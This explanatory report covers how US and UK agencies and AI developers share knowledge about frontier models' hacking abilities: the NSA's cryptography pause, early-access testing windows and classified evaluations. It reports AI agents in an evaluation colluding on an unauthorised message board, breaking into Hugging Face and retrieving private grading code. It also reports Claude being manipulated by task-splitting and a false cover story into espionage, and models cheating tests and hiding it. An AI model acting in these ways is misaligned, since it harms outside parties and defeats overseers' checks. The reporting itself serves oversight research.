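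The notice and the joint statement can both be true. The "significant threat" in the notice includes both the new discoveries and the older worry about quantum computers. The joint statement rules out a threat that is both immediate and widespread, but a threat could still be widespread and some years away, or immediate and limited to a few attackers and targets. The two documents also have different readers. A secret cable may still be sensitive in ten years, when a bank customer's password may be worthless, and the notice says that adversaries already collect encrypted data to read later. Some military equipment is also very hard to update once it is in the field.

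*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that the warnings confused many readers, and that experts had to explain there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Anthropic's lattice papers, published two days before the warnings, added to the confusion. On December 2, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) could not establish whether the agencies meant those papers, and the NCSC clarified this only the next day.

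The agencies made their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies". The NSA is the US government's code-breaking agency, so it should need less help with a mathematical result than with almost anything else a model produces. The consultation suggests that the companies that discovered the result still knew things the NSA wanted to know. The NSA could also have consulted them as a courtesy, because it needed their public support.

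#### The request to stop

Two anonymous sources in the Reuters report said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. VandeHei is less sure that all three did. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, cites a New York Times report that the agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. The companies don't mention a pause in their joint statement. They argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests that they had at least some reservations.

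The NSA is considering going further, according to the same sources, as relayed by Geo News. People in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA would see any significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

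A first look would entitle the NSA to findings that the companies have so far reported voluntarily, but the agency would still depend on company staff to notice a finding and recognise its significance. The pause may even leave everyone knowing less. If the developers stop looking while their models keep improving, the best result they have seen stays the same and their elicitation gap grows. One of the sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On the other hand, VandeHei reports a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the companies' work, and a pause leaves less to steal.

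#### Whether the NSA already knew

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) raises the possibility that the NSA already knew of these weaknesses, which would reverse what this case appears to show. He points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether it did. The agency claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country, and outsiders know very little about what they have achieved since the Second World War.

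The NSA's behaviour in 2026 doesn't show whether it already knew about the weaknesses. It would have had reason to want the companies to stop looking whether it needed time to replace vulnerable systems or had been exploiting the weaknesses for years. The NCSC's chief technology officer said that the discovery was new, which is some evidence against earlier knowledge, at least in Britain. But his information came from the Americans, and an official who knew of older secret work could hardly have told journalists about it. The developers clearly told the agencies something and probably knew it first, but the public record isn't enough to confirm that they did.

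### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025

A year earlier, Anthropic had gained a different kind of knowledge from usage records. In mid-September 2025 it noticed suspicious activity in some accounts using Claude Code, its programming agent. It spent about ten days investigating, closed the accounts as it identified them, and told the affected organisations and the authorities. In November it published its findings as *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributing the campaign with high confidence to a group working for the Chinese state.

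The attackers chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. They built a system that gave Claude one small technical task at a time, so that no single request looked like an attack. They also told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm on a defensive test. Claude then mapped networks, found and tested vulnerabilities, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation, for example to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation.

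A cyber agency would have struggled to arrive at those figures. Investigators at a victim's office see the traces of an intrusion, and this one mostly used common tools that human hackers also use. They might have guessed from the speed that software was in charge. But they could not have seen the instructions or counted how often a person intervened, whereas Anthropic had the attackers' requests and the model's replies in order.

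The records also contained false claims. Claude sometimes told its operators that it had obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Someone who read only the conversations would have overestimated the damage. An investigator needs the victims' logs to find out what the attackers took. The records cover only the model's part in the operation, so they don't show much about who wanted the data and what happened to it. An intelligence agency that already followed the group might know both.

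How much of this knowledge reached other defenders is debatable. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the published report for containing no indicators of compromise, the technical details (such as server addresses) that let an organisation check whether the same attackers have accessed its network. The public learned from the report that such a campaign was possible, but got little help in detecting another. Anthropic may have given the indicators to the authorities privately.

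Anthropic also learned about this only after a hostile group had shown it. By then the model was already on sale, and Anthropic had tested its hacking ability before release. Anthropic wrote that it had expected such abilities to develop but was struck by how quickly they had done so at scale.

### Developers surprised by their own models

That admission raises the most serious objection to the idea that developers know best. They can have a model for months, with every version and record of it, and still not foresee what it will do. If this happens often, the developer knowledge that a government relies on is less complete than it appears.

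In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI has also said that on July 19 five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on its own research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to the company's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

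OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation, so it must at least have suspected that a single agent could exploit real software. It is much less likely to have known what hundreds of agents could do together, because testing agents separately doesn't measure that.

A developer could measure every agent's skill correctly and still badly misjudge what the group can do, as a calculation shows, again with invented figures. Suppose an attack needs two discoveries, and each agent has a 0.5 percent chance of making each of them, independently. If 1,200 agents work in isolation, a single agent has to make both discoveries, and the chance that any of them does is about 3 percent. If they share what they find, different agents can make the two discoveries, and the chance that the group makes both is over 99 percent.

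OpenAI presumably held a good deal of evidence of what the agents were doing during the incident, because they ran on its systems. But 1,200 agents write more than any team of people can follow, so having the records didn't mean that anyone had read them. METR, an outside evaluator, was still helping to explain the incident the following month, when its report on the agents' motives came out.

California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI could have foreseen that capable agents might try to get out of a test without foreseeing the message board or the choice of target. The general risk would have justified stronger isolation, but Hugging Face could not have learned from it what to defend against.

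The break-in is stronger evidence against the claim that developers understand their models than against the claim that they know more than agencies do. An agency with less access would probably have been at least as surprised. OpenAI's elicitation gap was large, and the agencies' gaps were probably larger. Even if OpenAI had sent the NSA every test result it had in June, the NSA might have had no warning of what the agents would do in July.

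## Early access: what governments are given to test

Early access lets a government use a model before its general release, so its agencies can test the model themselves instead of relying on the results a developer chooses to send. The term covers very different arrangements. A government tester may get a login to the ordinary service a week before the public does, or a copy without safeguards, on the government's own classified computers, three months ahead.

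### What a tester can and cannot learn

A tester may have generous access in one respect and almost none in another, so it helps to take the dimensions separately:

- Starting date: A tester who first sees the model two weeks before release can't observe what it does while only company staff are using it, and has little time to follow up an odd result. Very early access has the opposite drawback, because the developer may go on training the model and release a different version.
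- Safeguards: A tester who has only the version with safeguards often can't tell whether the model is unable to write an exploit or is holding back because of its training.
- Tools and further training: A tester who can't connect their own hacking software won't find out what the model could do for a skilled team that has such software. If they can't train the model further, they won't know whether a few thousand examples of real intrusions would bring out abilities that prompts don't.
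- Reasoning: Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the developer may show customers only a summary. Without the full text, a tester will find it harder to work out why a run failed, or whether the model realised it was in a test. Even the full text is incomplete, since the models that AISI caught cheating often left the cheating out.
- Weights: These are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who holds them can run the model on their own machines. A tester without them usually sends every task to the developer's servers, so an agency would have to show the company any secret task it wanted to try. It also has to trust that the model behind the service is the one customers will get.
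- Training records: A tester without them can't easily tell whether a high score came from skill or from having seen the answers in training.
- Classified use: A tester who can't put the model on a classified system can't find out how well it works with the government's own secret tools, or against a copy of a real foreign network.

Limited access can leave even an experienced tester dependent on the developer for evidence. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it through an API, the interface customers' software uses to send requests to a model. The model did so well on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks that the results gave no upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged the model to be roughly in line with the existing trend, partly because Anthropic had shared "a small amount of additional evidence" that pointed the same way. The tasks were about software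 and research rather than hacking, but a cyber agency with the same access would face the same difficulty.

### One model and two opposite conclusions

Suppose two teams give the same model the same 40 tasks, and in each task the model must write a working exploit for a known flaw. The figures are invented.

Team A tests the model through the public service. The model refuses 34 of the 40 tasks, attempts the other 6 and solves 2. The team reports a success rate of 5 percent and tells ministers that the model is of little use to attackers. Team B tests a version without safeguards, which attempts all 40 tasks and solves 26, including the 2 solved in Team A's test. Team B reports a success rate of 65 percent and tells ministers that the model is dangerous.

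Both teams counted correctly. Team A measured what an ordinary customer gets, and Team B measured what the model can do for someone who has bypassed the safeguards, such as a thief who has stolen the weights. The six tasks the model attempted for Team A are not a fair sample, because the safeguards presumably let through the tasks that looked least like attacks. Team A therefore can't correct for the refusals by counting only those six, which would give 2 out of 6, or 33 percent.

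Team A's figure could also go out of date as soon as someone publishes a jailbreak. The model can solve 24 of the 34 tasks it refuses, so a jailbreak that works on a random half of the refused tasks would let a customer solve 12 more on average. The success rate on the public service would rise from 5 to 35 percent without any change to the model.

Team B's test is also limited, because it can't show that the safeguards currently block most of the danger. Ministers who saw only the 65 percent figure might restrict a model that is fairly safe in public use. They need both numbers to decide whether to worry about the model itself or about how long the safeguards will keep working.

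### The American agreements

CAISI made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed the institute and later renegotiated the agreements. In May 2026 a spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were continuing under updated memorandums of understanding, but the public statements did not explain what had changed in practice.

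On May 5 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* describes what the agreements with developers allow:

- CAISI can evaluate models before the public can use them, and again after release.
- Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or no safeguards.
- Testing can take place in classified environments.
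- Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part. They also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes.

This is much better than Team A's position. The taskforce could bring in people from agencies that break into foreign networks, and they might suggest a tool that CAISI hadn't thought of connecting. The announcement doesn't name the member agencies or give an example of a test they changed, so it's hard to judge how often this happens.

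By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. This count gives little indication of depth, since an evaluation could take two days or two months, and CAISI did not say how many concerned hacking. It said developers "frequently" supplied models without their full safeguards, so some may have kept them on. CAISI did not say in the announcement whether it received the models' full reasoning, weights or training records.

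The agreements did not cover every large developer. On June 24 the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). A developer that hasn't signed can still talk to the government, but CAISI has no standing arrangement to test its next model before release.

#### The NSA's request for "all the models"

The Commerce Department had made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing, but the NSA also wanted to deal with the companies directly. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference in August 2026 (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Kosiba didn't say which companies were involved, or whether any had given the agency an unreleased model.

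Defense One suggests that the NSA might use a model through a service the company controls, run a version inside a government environment, or receive a model to test the security of classified networks. These kinds of access differ in how easily they can be withdrawn. Parts of the NSA lost access to Claude Mythos 5 for a time during the dispute over export controls in June. An agency with its own copy of the weights would have been harder to cut off, although a legal order could still have stopped it from using them.

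Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the NSA was already using versions of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally. The agency was testing the defences of US military networks and judging how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An outside evaluator could hardly do the work on foreign networks.

The White House told developers in August that the new testing programme would not include open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The NSA can test such a model without permission once it is published. But without an arrangement for early access, the agency may get the model on the same day as foreign intelligence services and criminal groups, when the developer can no longer take it back.

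### Britain's arrangements

AISI's access is also voluntary, since British law doesn't require developers to hand over their models. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues still describe the British arrangement as "a more institutionalized government role" than the American one, mainly because AISI has an established practice of testing models before release.

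AISI's published tests describe its access more concretely than CAISI's announcement does. OpenAI disabled the cyber safeguards on its Astra models for AISI. AISI also got a second checkpoint of Mythos Preview and could read enough of the models' written reasoning to check for cheating. The publications don't show that AISI has any developer's model weights or can see how a company trained its models.

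The two institutes' totals don't show which has better access, because CAISI counts evaluations while AISI counts systems, and one system may go through several evaluations.

Britain's position is also more fragile, because American companies own most of the models it wants to test. The US administration's framework for early access was still unpublished on October 13, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that it was unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, AISI might have to wait until the NSA had finished with a model, or until the public could use it. AISI published its results on the Astra models in December, so the framework had evidently not ended its work with OpenAI by then, but the results don't show how early AISI got the models.

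### The 30-day window

The executive order of June 2 added a route meant for the models that are best at hacking. Under section 3(b), it would work roughly like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a covered frontier model.
2. The director of the NSA decides, using a secret threshold.
3. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
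4. The developer and the government work together to choose the partners who will get it early.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model two days before the partners got it would still comply with the order. The period ends when partners get the model, which may be well before the public release, so the government could have the model for much longer than 30 days before ordinary customers do. The order sets no time limit for the NSA director's decision. If the agencies needed three weeks of testing to reach it, they would in effect have had three weeks of access before the 30-day period began.

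Under the order's early-access window, the government would get a model before other companies do, whereas many companies had Mythos Preview before some US agencies did. The government would also have a say in which companies get access next, although the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that there are no public criteria for a trusted partner.

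#### Ninety days, thirty or fourteen

The draft order that President Trump was due to sign on May 21 allowed up to 90 days. He rejected it hours before the signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. BGR considers the cut to 30 days a minor win for the industry in an order that otherwise changed very little.

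The best argument for 90 days is that good testing is slow. An agency might want to see a model fail 299 times in a row before concluding that its success rate is below 1 percent. With ten copies of a range like Zero Energy running day and night, 299 runs would take about 19 days at 15.4 hours each, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, or about 53 days at 42.6 hours each, the median for GPT-6 Astra. Those medians come from successful runs, and failed ones may well take longer. The agency would also need time to repair faulty tools, read the records and retry failed tasks with better methods. A longer window would also let the government use the model to find and fix flaws in its own systems before anyone else could exploit them.

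Ninety days would be a long wait for the companies that fix most of the software everyone uses. Microsoft and Google can repair their own products, while an agency that finds a flaw in them still has to ask the company for a patch. If the government had kept Mythos Preview to itself for three months, many of the flaws that the partners began fixing in the spring might have gone unpatched until the summer. Developers also worry about foreign rivals. If Chinese models are only 90 days behind, as some estimate, waiting the full period could erase an American company's lead in the market, though not its lead in development, because the company could keep using the model itself.

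Fourteen days of early access would burden developers the least, and the tested model would probably be close to the version they release. Two weeks is enough to run existing tests, but it leaves hardly any time to respond if a model passes them all, which is when a government would most want to know more. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, so even the 90-day window would have been too short to build a comparable one from scratch.

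Thirty days is a defensible compromise if the agencies have their tests ready and get the model without safeguards. But the order does not require the developer to remove safeguards or show its training records. The government would probably learn less from ninety days in Team A's position than from ten days in Team B's.

#### How voluntary the window is

Although the order rules out a compulsory licence, developers still have good reasons to take part. Levi and colleagues warn that a company that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* adds that a developer can only learn whether its model is covered by engaging with the government, because the tests are classified.

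In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the think tank Center for American Progress goes further and calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Events in June gave that claim some support. Ten days after the president signed the order, the government restricted two Anthropic models by other means, which showed every developer that it could stop a release. But later that month the White House was still asking Meta for its models and hoping for an agreement, which suggests that developers could still decline.

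The administration finalised its tests in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI had breached other companies' systems, according to Rozen (2026), *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. A White House official did not immediately say what the tests measured or how the government would report the results. The framework was still hidden on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about*, so outsiders can't tell whether its terms are stricter or looser than the order suggests.

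### The months before the window opens

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The 30-day window comes just before external deployment. By then, the company may have been using the model for months to write code, run experiments or look for vulnerabilities.

For Mythos Preview, the gap would have been small. If partners got the model three weeks before the April 7 announcement, a full 30-day window before their access would have had to open on February 15, when Anthropic was not yet using even an early version. The government would have missed almost nothing, but Anthropic would have had to delay its partners' access.

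The early-access window opens a set time before a planned release, so it works much less well for a model that the company doesn't plan to release. Unreleased models found the weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and the government learned of those weaknesses because the companies reported them. CAISI's other agreements can cover unreleased models, and the order lets developers ask about models still in development, but in both cases the developer has to bring the model to the government.

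Testing shortly before release also comes too late to prevent accidents during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier. Apollo Research is an evaluator that was seeking this kind of work, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Still, the timing supports the argument, because testers who arrived after the break-in could help explain it but not warn Hugging Face.

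### Private evaluators inside the companies

Some private evaluators had this kind of early access before the June order. Between February 16 and March 16, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a non-profit, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. More than three months later, the White House was still pressing Meta to sign an agreement. METR was studying whether the companies' own AI agents might act against them, so its access doesn't prove that it knew more than the government about the hacking ability of Meta's models.

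In October Anthropic went further and gave a team of six from METR "employee-like access", aiming to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Under the older terms, METR worked only from an internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether, though it did not (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

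The deeper access soon led to a disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator who had seen only the public report would have found this much harder to argue.

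METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers catch up. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

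OpenAI announced its own programme with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mostly report to OpenAI's own researchers.

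OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the terms fell short of the promise. Apollo Research, for example, cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

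Even so, the published terms give Transluce some things that CAISI's announcement doesn't mention:

| | CAISI, under its agreements with developers | Transluce, at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Yes, some | At least one internal-only model |
| Reduced safeguards | Frequently | Not mentioned |
| Raw reasoning | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Training records | Not mentioned | Transcripts from some training runs |
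| Classified testing | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Length of access | Not mentioned | Six weeks from early December |

A blank in CAISI's column may only mean that the government prefers not to publicize what it gets. Based on the public evidence, private evaluators probably see more of how some companies train and supervise their models than the government does. The government is better placed to test the models as weapons, because it can give professional hackers a model without safeguards and test it against secret targets. None of the private assessments announced in October and November focused mainly on offensive hacking.

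Cyber agencies may also never receive the evaluators' findings. Transluce can't publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models. It sends its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the announced terms don't mention sending them to any government. If Transluce found an unexpected hacking ability in one of these models, the NSA would probably still depend on OpenAI to report it.

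## Classified evaluation: what secret knowledge adds and what secrecy hides

Cyber agencies know things about hacking that a frontier developer can't learn by testing its own model. In a classified evaluation, an agency uses this knowledge to test a model and keeps the tasks, and often the results, secret. The agency can learn things about the model that public benchmarks can't show, but hardly anyone outside the government can check its findings.

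### What the agencies know

Agencies rarely describe this knowledge, but their missions and a few remarks by officials give a fair idea of what it covers:

- Real targets and defences: An agency that has spent years inside a foreign network knows what software runs there, which alarms work and how quickly the defenders respond. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, gave a hint of this in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). If the command trained a model "to go hack an entire country", he said, it would know beforehand about the hospitals and schools.
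- Tools and methods: Agencies probably have exploits for flaws that nobody has reported, and software for staying hidden after a break-in. Some of the best tools at the NSA's headquarters have long been highly classified, according to VandeHei.
- Operational experience: People who break into networks for a living know how attacks go wrong. An exploit crashes the target, for example, or an administrator changes a password at the wrong moment. They also know how long a job took without AI, which is the baseline for measuring uplift.
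- Intelligence on foreign systems: The NSA takes in intercepted foreign communications and signals from radar and weapons systems every day, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. It may therefore know which software flaws a foreign service is using, or how good an unreleased Chinese model is.

A developer's usage records contain little of this. Microsoft both develops models and makes some of the most widely attacked software. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, it argues that combining government expertise with its own experience puts both in a better position to anticipate risks. Microsoft was announcing a partnership with the testers, so it had an interest in presenting their contribution as valuable.

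### How a secret test can reverse a public ranking

The public range The Last Ones lacks defenders. An agency could use its own experience to add them, and the result might be very different.

Suppose Model X completes 90 percent of its attacks on an undefended range and Model Y completes 60 percent. X works noisily and takes 30 steps that could set off an alarm, while Y takes only 5. The agency knows from past operations that the defenders of a particular foreign network notice such a step 10 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of staying unnoticed is 0.9^30 for X, or about 4 percent, and 0.9^5 for Y, or about 59 percent. Multiplying by the success rates on the range gives the chance of succeeding unnoticed:

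| Chance that defenders notice each noisy step | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent (the public range) | 90% | 60% |
| 1 percent | 67% | 57% |
| 10 percent | 4% | 35% |

These figures are invented, but they show why the agency's knowledge matters. The developer can count the noisy steps in its own records, but only someone who knows the network can say whether its defenders notice 1 percent of those steps or 10 percent. That rate determines which model is more dangerous there.

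Secret knowledge can also change how much a finding matters. If a model discovers a flaw in a common email server, the developer sees one more bug among thousands. An agency might recognise it as the flaw a hostile intelligence service used last month, and want it patched before the others. It might also recognise it as a flaw its own operators rely on, which would give it a reason not to disclose it.

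The developer therefore knows more about the model, while the agency knows more about the target. But an agency's experience can also mislead it. A test built around how its own people work mainly measures how well the model fits their methods, even though the model may find a route that no human operator would have tried. A result from a copy of one foreign network is also weak evidence of how well the model could attack a domestic water company.

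### What the NSA and Cyber Command do with frontier models

Officials have described some uses on the record, including one that involves intelligence analysis rather than hacking. David Imbordino, head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said in September 2026 that the agency was looking at how AI could help it triage far more of the data it collects. Comparing scattered pieces of information may now take analysts days or weeks, and AI would make it much faster.

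Novotny told Axios in the spring that Cyber Command intends to test and deploy the strongest models it can get, whichever company or country they come from. It is building systems that let its operators switch between models, including open Chinese ones. Novotny's job covers both attack and defence, and 2026 is the first year the command has had money set aside for AI. It was using some of that money to pilot commercial models, so his remarks are good evidence of testing and planning but not of attacks.

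He also ruled out using a "human-out-of-the-loop tool", although the command is testing different levels of human oversight. Cyber Command would therefore use a model alongside trained operators, whereas public cyber ranges mostly measure what a model does alone. A model that gets stuck at step 20 of an attack may be nearly as useful as one that finishes, if an operator can get it past that step in five minutes. An agency can test operators and models together using its own staff.

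The reports of offensive use by the NSA rely on unnamed sources. In June, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. According to Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, the newspaper's two sources said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. The report predates the release of Mythos 5, so it presumably concerns Mythos Preview.

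Curry (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* that the NSA first tried the model on its own systems, then used it to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, and then began to explore offensive uses. Curry adds that the engineers were showing officials how to use the model and building custom applications. Both accounts draw on the same Financial Times report, so they don't confirm each other, and neither establishes whether the engineers or the model took part in live operations.

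Taken with the New York Times report that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks, this is fairly good evidence that the agency was preparing to use the model in attacks. Nobody has publicly confirmed that it has broken into anything with a frontier model. Curry also mentions a March report that the Pentagon used Claude before and during the Iran war, but that could mean many things other than hacking.

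The engineers would have helped the NSA with elicitation, where an agency is most likely to lag behind a developer. Anthropic probably learned less in return, because engineers who work on secret projects can't describe them to colleagues without clearance. The company had already tried to influence how the military used its models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, it refused to let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose", and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply chain risk. When the work is secret, a developer has little except its contract to rely on, and Anthropic and the Pentagon couldn't agree on one.

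### The 2024 memorandum and the nuclear precedent

The NSA's role in testing goes back to a national security memorandum on AI that President Biden issued on October 24, 2024. The memorandum gave the agency 120 days to develop the ability to run fast, systematic, classified tests of how far AI models could assist offensive cyber operations. It assigned voluntary unclassified testing to the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. The NSA's deadline fell a month after President Trump took office, and the agency has said little publicly about what it built.

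The memorandum also called for tests of nuclear risks, and these provide the best-documented example of secret knowledge reaching a developer in a usable form. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, worked with Anthropic in roughly these steps:

1. From 2024, NNSA staff questioned Claude in a classified environment to find out whether it could reveal dangerous nuclear information.
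2. The agency drew up a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear technology from a harmless one. It wrote the list so that Anthropic's technical staff were allowed to see it.
3. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into the two groups.
4. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the classifier had been 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests and that it was already running on some of Claude's traffic.

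Without revealing how to build a bomb or reading customers' conversations, the NNSA could give Anthropic a rule for recognising when someone was getting close to the agency's secrets.

This would be harder to repeat with hacking. The physics of a nuclear weapon changes slowly, so a list of warning signs stays useful for years, while a list based on current software flaws might be out of date within weeks. Very few people have a good reason to ask for detailed weapon designs, but thousands of security staff ask a model to write exploits to test their own networks. The NNSA had no wish to use Claude as a weapon, whereas the NSA has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking, and so has more reason to keep its knowledge to itself.

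### Section 3(a) and the label a developer can't refuse

The June 2026 executive order went further than the memorandum by giving the test results an official status. Section 3(a) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and setting a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.

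Developers can refuse to hand over a model for early access, but they can't refuse the label. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, the head of the Abundance Institute, who objected to this and complained that companies could neither see nor contest the benchmark. The order contains no appeal procedure, and under its closing provisions it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

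Officials are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it isn't clear who decides what is appropriate. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote in a letter that the order gives this power to the NSA director (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). The order's text supports a narrower reading, in which the director determines which models are covered and the bodies that jointly run the process handle the sharing. If Budd is right, one official controls both the determination and the developer's access to the evidence for it.

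The practical effect of the label is also uncertain. Under the order, it makes a model eligible for the early-access scheme and for officials' help in choosing partners. Neither is a penalty, but a developer might still worry that customers would avoid a model the NSA had declared dangerous, or that the government would later impose stricter rules on models with the label.

### The August framework

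Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House said on August 3 the voluntary framework was final but did not disclose when companies would start using it. The next day, officials reviewed the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish it, and said it was unclear whether the text was final.

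What outsiders know of the contents comes mostly from unnamed people. The following points are from Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*:

- The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said that it clearly defines neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk".
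- Companies should submit models that are as close as possible to ready for launch, rather than early checkpoints.
- Several parts of the administration carry out the review together.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's own employees have limited access to it.

Asking for a launch-ready model lets the government test what customers will get. But that model normally has its safeguards on, and the published accounts don't establish whether the agencies also get a version without them. If the report is accurate, the limit on employees would be a striking change, because for up to 30 days the government could keep learning about the model while most of the company's staff could not.

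#### The exclusion of open-weight models

On August 4, White House officials told developers about the exclusion of open-weight models. The same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a conference that the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

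The exclusion makes some sense for Chinese models, whose developers would be very unlikely to send them to the NSA before release, but less for American open-weight models. Developers can't recall an open-weight model after release, so an early warning would be more useful than it is for a closed model.

These models are close enough to the leading ones to matter. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, was about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out about four months earlier, in February. Section 3(a) makes no exception for open weights, so the NSA could presumably still run its classified tests on a published model and label it, but the label would come too late to affect the release.

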